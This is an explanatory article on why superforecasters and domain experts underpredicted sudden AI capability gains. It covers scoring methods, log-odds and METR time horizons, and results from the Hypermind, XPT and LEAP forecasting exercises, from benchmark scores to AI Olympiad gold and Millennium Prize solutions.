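# Why Generalist Forecasters Underpredict Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

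## What is a capability jump, and how is a forecast of one judged?

A generalist forecaster puts probabilities on future events across many subjects without being a specialist in the one at hand. Since at least 2021, research groups have asked generalists how quickly artificial intelligence will improve. On several prominent questions, they gave low odds to results that then arrived early, including high scores on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few misses like these could be bad luck, or they could come from a bias, a tendency to err repeatedly in the same direction. Telling which requires a clear definition of a "sudden jump" and a way to judge whether a probability was right or wrong.

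### Who the forecasters are

The best-studied generalist forecasters are the superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. The project was a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, mostly on geopolitical questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's pooled forecasts beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. It also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone, so their accuracy reflects real skill, at least on geopolitics.

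A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the question. For AI, this usually means a researcher or a policy specialist, though the label can be applied more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute with a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, as well as 63 computer scientists and 57 people who worked in industry.

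Insiders work at a company building frontier AI, or hear from people who do, and may know results that nobody has published. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied one such company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

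Tournament organisers collect forecasts by writing a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with one probability, and a question about a quantity with several percentiles that together sketch a probability distribution. Organisers then pool the answers into an aggregate forecast, often by taking the median. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast of a quantity, made in January 2026: how long a software task the best AI would manage by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40, meaning that Cotra saw a one-in-five chance of a result below 15 hours and the same chance of one above 40.

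### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most AI forecasting questions concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually as a percentage correct. Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, which makes long trends harder to study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. Most benchmarks also saturate within years or even months of their release, meaning that the leading systems all score near the ceiling and the scores no longer distinguish them.

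*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon, a measure with no built-in ceiling. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

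Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. Toby Ord highlights the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, as the half-life in Ord's title would imply, a 50% horizon of two hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third,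 always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models' horizon is now about a human work week and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a bit more than threefold when it doubles every seven months.

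The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

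### Level jumps, slope changes and threshold crossings

Suppose a capability index stands at 100 and rises 10 points a year. If a new training method adds 15 points in a single month and the index then goes back to rising 10 points a year, it has made a level jump. A forecaster who had extended the old line would be 15 points too low at the end of the year, and by the same amount five years later. The forecaster can remove the whole error by restarting the line from the latest score.

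Now suppose the index doesn't leap but begins to rise 20 points a year. This slope change looks milder at first, but the same forecaster, who still expects 10 points a year, is 10 points too low after one year, 20 after two and 50 after five. Restarting the forecast from the latest score helps only for a while, because the assumed rate is still wrong.

Some AI data show changes in slope. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one capability scale, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 units apart. The best-fitting break in the trend is in April 2024, when progress at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a newer estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3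 to 3 times.

A jump in level is easy to confuse with a change in slope when there are only a few data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph for Anthropic's models and thought the data fitted quite well with a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone.

AI can cross a threshold without any change in the underlying process. Suppose a gold medal takes 35 points out of 42, and the best AI system improves by 5 points a year, from 22 to 27 to 32 to 37. The answer to "would it win gold?" is no for the first three years and yes in the fourth. Long tasks are similar. If a job has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99% lifts the success rate for the whole job from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%.

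Some apparent jumps in language models may result from how their answers are scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which sharp "emergent" gains gave way to steady progress when researchers scored answers by log-probability, a measure of how likely the model was to give them, instead of marking them right or wrong. For someone who needs the whole job done, the point at which a model can do it is still what matters, and a forecaster who gets that date wrong has made a real mistake.

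### Log-odds

Percentages can make steady progress look sudden even without a pass mark. Converting a score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), corrects for this. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. The scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where one or two percentage points can represent a lot of progress.

Take a system that starts at 2% on some benchmark and gains exactly one unit of log-odds every six months:

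| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | – |
| 6 | −2.9 | 5% | 3 |
| 12 | −1.9 | 13% | 8 |
| 18 | −0.9 | 29% | 16 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 53% | 24 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 75% | 22 |

Someone who extrapolated the first six months of percentages in a straight line would predict a score of about 18% at month 30. The actual score is 75%, even though the underlying rate of improvement has not increased.

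Ho and colleagues build this shape into their model. They set a system's score on a benchmark equal to σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a percentage. The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all of similar difficulty. The log-odds of the score are therefore α(C − D), which rises steadily if C does. Ho and colleagues put the long-run frontier gain at about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, a benchmark with an α of about 3.6 would follow the table's schedule.

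Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no known scale, including log-odds, is the true measure of capability. On the log-odds scale, the step from 27% to 50% equals the step from 73% to 88% only because the modeller chose the logistic curve, and other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. The size of a jump therefore depends on the scale used, and this is also true of time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. That increase is a little over one doubling, but in hours it exceeds everything AI had achieved before, as Lewis notes.

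### Marking a forecast

The simplest check compares the median forecast with the outcome, but which of two errors is larger can depend on the scale. A forecast of 18% against an outcome of 75% is off by 57 percentage points, or 2.6 units of log-odds. A forecast of 75% against an outcome of 98% is off by only 23 points, but by 2.8 units of log-odds.

The median also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. To judge that, we look at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. The score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an uninformed 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they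 believe. Someone who believes 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 10% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A perfect score is 0, and more negative scores are worse. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 5% and 1% get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.90 and 0.98, but their log scores are −3.0 and −4.6. The choice of score can therefore determine how bad forecasters look when they are criticized for giving tiny probabilities to things that happened.

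Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. When they forecast quantities, about a tenth of outcomes will land in the top tenth of their distributions, and about a tenth in the bottom tenth. Lewis's problem does not affect calibration, because an outcome above the 90th percentile stays above it whether it is measured in hours, doublings or log-odds.

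It is hard to judge a forecaster from a single case such as Cotra's. By March 2026 Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours with ten months of the forecast period left. But the 95% confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles. If the "work week" in METR's November update means 40 hours, the result is around Cotra's 80th percentile, though METR used a revised set of tasks. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five.

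A run of such results is harder to attribute to chance. On ten independent questions, a calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of seeing at least one outcome in the top tenth of their forecast distribution, so one big surprise is weak evidence of bias. The chance of four or more is about 1.3%. If several outcomes fall in the top tenth and none in the bottom tenth, bias becomes a better explanation than chance.

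That calculation depends heavily on the surprises being independent. A single new training method can raise scores on every mathematics benchmark in the same year, and ten surprises with one cause are closer to one surprise than to ten. Selection also matters, because people remember the spectacular misses and forget the questions on which the forecasters were right or expected too much. A fair test therefore needs every question in a tournament, and preferably several years of questions. Sarma and colleagues find that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy on the largest question, when AI will match people at most work.

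## How far off were the forecasts made in 2021 and 2022?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to run a contest on forecasting AI progress. A year later the XPT, a larger tournament, put some of the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts. Both recorded probability distributions as well as best guesses, so we can see how unlikely the forecasters thought the actual results were.

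### The Hypermind contest

Entrants forecast the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years.

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released, consists of contest problems for strong high school students and requires an answer instead of a choice from a list. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter in which Cotra and Kelsey Piper looked back on the contest in 2023, reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on MATH. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from school, college and professional exams, where guessing earns about 25%.

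The other two benchmarks test vision. In Something Something v2, a system has to recognise the action in a short video. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures robustness by having a system classify small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
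| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The crowd's forecasts were too low on three benchmarks and too high on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because capabilities had improved faster than forecast while robustness, a property related to safety, had improved more slowly. But the errors on the two vision benchmarks were small, and the forecasters had given scores like the actual ones a reasonable chance.

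The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. On MATH, the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. But both misses were on language-model benchmarks, so they may have had a common cause.

The forecasters expected large gains on MATH. The best score when they made their predictions was 6.9%, and their median forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at the time by how much progress they predicted. AI passed 50% in 2022, three years earlier than the median forecast. By 2025, a leading model had scored 97% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

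The first-year miss was large partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high. Timing doesn't explain the whole error, because the forecasts for the next year were also far too low. The original median for June 2023 was 21%, and the best eligible score by then was 69.6%.

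### How much the platform explains

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution entrants could submit, and the limit varied by question. The crowd's range for MATH in 2025 was only about 40% to 60%, which is very narrow for a forecast four years ahead. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, wrote at the time that all the forecasts should have been substantially wider. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, Lifland reports finishing 70th out of 146 in the first year, slightly above average despite missing badly on two questions.

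The cap could explain much more of the surprise on MMLU than on MATH. If the crowd's forecast was a bell curve, it would need a modest standard deviation of about 6 percentage points to put the actual MMLU score at the 95th percentile. For MATH it would need about 23 points, and a bell curve that wide, centred on 12.7%, would put more than a quarter of its probability on scores below zero. A sensible MATH forecast that allowed for 50% would have needed a long tail on the upper side only.

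Lifland's own estimates are consistent with this. On MATH, Lifland hadn't made the forecast as wide as the interface allowed, and was 90% sure that the actual result of 50.3% would have been above the forecast's 95th percentile even with a better interface. On MMLU, Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that looser limits would have brought the result inside the 90% interval. Looser limits would have done little to correct the medians, which were 38 points too low on MATH and 10 points too low on MMLU.

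The choice of forecasters may also explain some of the error. Both Planned Obsolescence and Sarma and colleagues call them superforecasters, but the contest appears to have been open to anyone, and Lifland, for one, doesn't hold the title. The forecasters also had little reason to work hard. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was about $20 per question. He later suspected that this group either wasn't very good at AI questions or wasn't trying hard enough. The contest is therefore weak evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense.

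A separate forecast suggests that better forecasters would also have underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety used different software, which allowed a distribution of any shape. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached in June 2022.

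Knowing more about AI did not obviously help in 2021 either. Steinhardt and Lifland both expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did. Steinhardt had the impression that most machine learning researchers expected even slower progress. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. This evidence is anecdotal, since few researchers wrote down forecasts, and Planned Obsolescence found none comparable to Steinhardt's.

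### The 2023 comparison

In July 2022, two and a half weeks after the Minerva result, Steinhardt registered personal forecasts of June 2023 results on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with forecasts from Hypermind, the XPT's two groups and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

The best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, and GPT-4 had raised the MMLU record to 86.4%. These results were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast distributions. The Metaculus crowd had expected slightly faster progress than Steinhardt and, in his judgment, did slightly better overall.

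Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although their question stayed open a month past the date used for the other two. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had publicly called this too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva, should give about 74.2%. The actual result, 86.4%, was far outside their distribution. But on MATH they did better than Steinhardt, with a narrower forecast that still contained the result. Sarma and colleagues write that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, which is true of MMLU but not of MATH.

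A participant in both Hypermind and the XPT said Hypermind did poorly partly because its traders were less well informed and partly because its charts displayed the current score, which probably pulled uninformed guesses down towards it. The participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

It is encouraging that Steinhardt and Metaculus improved, but their task was easier than a year earlier. They already knew about Minerva, and the MATH record then rose by about 19 points in a year, compared with 43 the year before. They might have done as badly as everyone else if they had made the same forecasts in June.

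Steinhardt listed possible improvements on MATH and guessed how much each would add, which makes the reasoning unusually easy to check. Combining a model's many attempts at a problem more cleverly might add 8 points, training on more mathematics about 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. Allowing that not all of these would happen, Steinhardt could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. Steinhardt later attributed about 8 points of the actual gain to training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. The predicted total was about right, but the gain came from a different mix of improvements, and Steinhardt had forgotten that new models would also learn from more data.

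The MATH forecasts might have looked too low if the contest's rules had been looser and its deadline slightly later. The paper that set the 69.6% record also contained a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that method used training data that the rules excluded. Within weeks, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The rules excluded that too, because human contestants can't use calculators.

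The XPT's forecasters were harder to compare because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt used the August 2023 Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the 2024 results because it drew on an extra year of data. A result should have a 5% chance of exceeding a well-placed 95th percentile. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

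In his final ranking, Steinhardt put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. He used two benchmarks, judged half of the groups against another forecast instead of actual results, and was ranking his own forecasts alongside the others. The XPT's groups were not scored on real outcomes until 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

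The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the chance of catastrophe or human extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so the institute added shorter-range questions to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future.

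The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two group sizes, but a reader commented there that 88 superforecasters contributed to the forecast of AI catastrophe, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them over three further stages. They could earn money for accuracy and for written arguments that persuaded others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly moved either group towards the other. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Forecasts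 closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) highlights four about AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students.

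| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each probability in the benchmark rows is for a score at least as high as the actual result, because forecasters who spread their probability over a range of scores give almost no chance to any exact score. XPT forecasters gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. Suppose someone's 75th percentile for a benchmark was 80% and their 95th was 92%, and the actual score was 88%. That score is two-thirds of the way from 80% to 92%, which puts it at about the 88th percentile, so this person gave a probability of about 12% to a score of 88% or higher.

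Read this way, the MATH and MMLU scores were at about the 91st and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' expectations. The QuALITY score was near the 80th percentile, which is unremarkable. The domain experts were nearly right on QuALITY, and the MATH and MMLU scores were at about the 79th and 75th percentiles of their expectations. The experts' forecasts were too low on every benchmark, but none of those three results should have shocked them.

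Olympiad gold was a much bigger surprise. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median domain expert in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, ten and five years earlier. If the forecasts are scored as yes-or-no predictions of gold by 2025, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the domain experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Their log scores, −3.8 and −2.5, separate the groups more clearly. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability of gold by 2025 is less precise than it looks, because it is below the lowest percentile that participants had to state and so depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

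The averages in the table give a rough test for bias. If a group is calibrated, the probabilities it gave to results at least as high as the actual ones should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average near 50%. The superforecasters' average was 9.7%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would have an average that low about once in a thousand tries. If one cause had pushed all four results to the same percentile, the chance would be 9.7%. The real chance must be between these limits, since all four questions depend on progress in language models but the percentiles differ. For the domain experts, the limits are about 4% and 25%, which is much weaker evidence of bias.

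The experts gave each of the four outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. They may have done better partly because they heard the news sooner. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score that Minerva reached at about the time those forecasts were due. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in later stages. At least one participant cited the miss in Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate future progress, but the superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low.

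The experts were not a typical sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the XPT's experts across all subjects had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where the risks of advanced AI are a common concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who take those risks seriously may also be more likely to expect rapid progress. Some forecasts also came from only a few specialists. For example, the AI experts' median date for the arrival of advanced AI was based on nine people's forecasts.

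A broader group of machine learning experts, surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, did worse. They forecast when AI would reach practical milestones, such as writing an essay for a high school history class or answering factual questions better than an expert. Planned Obsolescence notes that they expected these to take years, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved them within months. The XPT experts were more accurate than superforecasters only on certain subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions.

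Both XPT groups also underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. A rough estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is $60 million, which exceeded the superforecasters' figure less than five months after the tournament closed. For 2030, the two groups' medians were between about $100 million and $180 million. The experts started much higher on that question but lowered their forecasts after discussing it with the superforecasters. In a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

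## Did forecasters do better in 2025 and 2026?

The XPT's forecasters finished a month before ChatGPT came out. People forecasting AI in the summer of 2025 could use the systems whose progress they were predicting and read about how earlier forecasts had failed. The best record of what they expected is LEAP, the survey that the XPT's organisers launched that June. Its panelists still expected too little progress in mathematics and programming, though superforecasters no longer expected much less progress than experts did.

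### How LEAP works

Murphy and colleagues wanted a panel of people policymakers would be likely to consult. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Twenty of those in industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had already taken part in the institute's longer studies.

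About once a month, panelists answer five or six questions and explain their answers in writing. Each question comes with background, the latest known value and the rules for settling it. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for experts and 29 for the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, and there are prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

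For questions about quantities, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the institute scores each one separately. If the forecast for percentile τ is q and the outcome is x, the penalty is τ(x − q) when the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − τ)(q − x) when it is below. If a panelist's 75th percentile for a benchmark is 40%, an outcome of 50% gives a penalty of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, while an outcome of 30% gives a penalty of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Because of this 3:1 ratio, panelists minimize their expected penalty by reporting the value they think has a one-in-four chance of being exceeded.

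XPT forecasters also gave their 5th and 95th percentiles, which LEAP leaves out. When an outcome lands above a LEAP panelist's 75th percentile, the panelist gave a result that high less than a one-in-four chance, but that chance could have been 20% or 1%. LEAP therefore shows the direction of forecasters' errors better than it shows how unlikely they thought the outcomes were.

The experts who responded differed somewhat from the full group the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the answers to those questions exclude some of the people best placed to give them.

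### Benchmarks and time horizons

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares LEAP's forecasts, including those Todd made as a panelist, with what happened. The table gives the median forecasts for three measures of capability.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | about 40% |
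| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | – | – | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

The best FrontierMath score panelists saw when forecasting was 19%. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were reasonably good. The median expert's forecast was about nine points too low, but their 75th percentile was 41%, so the actual score fell within the range they considered most likely. The result surprised the public more, because their 75th percentile was 35%.

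The longer-range forecasts were much worse. The median expert's 75th percentile was 70% for the end of 2027 and 93% for the end of 2030, and a score of 94% is above both. In log-odds, the experts' median was 0.4 units too low for 2025 and is already more than 2.5 units too low for 2027, with over a year to go. Panelists with low forecasts had argued that the fastest progress was over, that suitable training data was scarce, or that AI companies didn't care enough about mathematics to keep working on it.

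The institute did not ask about the end of 2026. Drawing a straight line between each group's medians for 2025 and 2027 gives 43% for the experts and about 33% for the public, so both groups would probably have been more than 50 points too low. Todd reports forecasting 32% for the end of 2026, but the earliest date in the question was January 1, 2026. If the 32% was for that date, Todd was only 8 points too low.

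Experts, superforecasters and the public all underpredicted progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. Todd's own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also too low, though it was well above the average for all three groups.

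This benchmark has only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points, which makes the miss look more dramatic than it was. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five problems, while the experts had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026 and five for 2030. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI could solve.

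*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports time-horizon forecasts from a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, which for the experts implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

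METR's November estimate of about a work week, or 40 hours, is for 50% success. If the risk of failure is constant, as Ord assumes, that would mean about 13 hours at 80% success. The true ratio could be quite different, but even a tenth of the 50% horizon would be 4 hours, above every group's median. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks by then. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of the year and in October considered that on track.

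Panelists also underestimated how much AI would be used. Most thought it would assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, but the later estimate was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's comparison covers a handful of questions and is not a full scoring of LEAP. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters overshooting in AI Digest's survey for 2025.

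Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to have helped people predict how soon AI would master it. In a study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters when AI would reach a certain level on a virology test. Most specialists thought this would happen no earlier than 2030. AI reached that level in early 2025, before the institute published the study that July. A biologist can judge how hard such a test is for people, but the date also depends on how fast AI is improving, which biologists have no special reason to know.

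### The Millennium Prize Problems

The biggest surprise came in research mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of these problems. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Answers varied far more among the experts than between the groups. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

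AI researchers had recently expected a much longer wait. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave probabilities that imply an even chance by about 2037. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because LEAP also counted solutions in which AI only assisted. The two surveys also fell on either side of AI's Olympiad gold in July 2025.

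In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. AI had helped solve two of the six remaining problems within about 15 months of the LEAP survey, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

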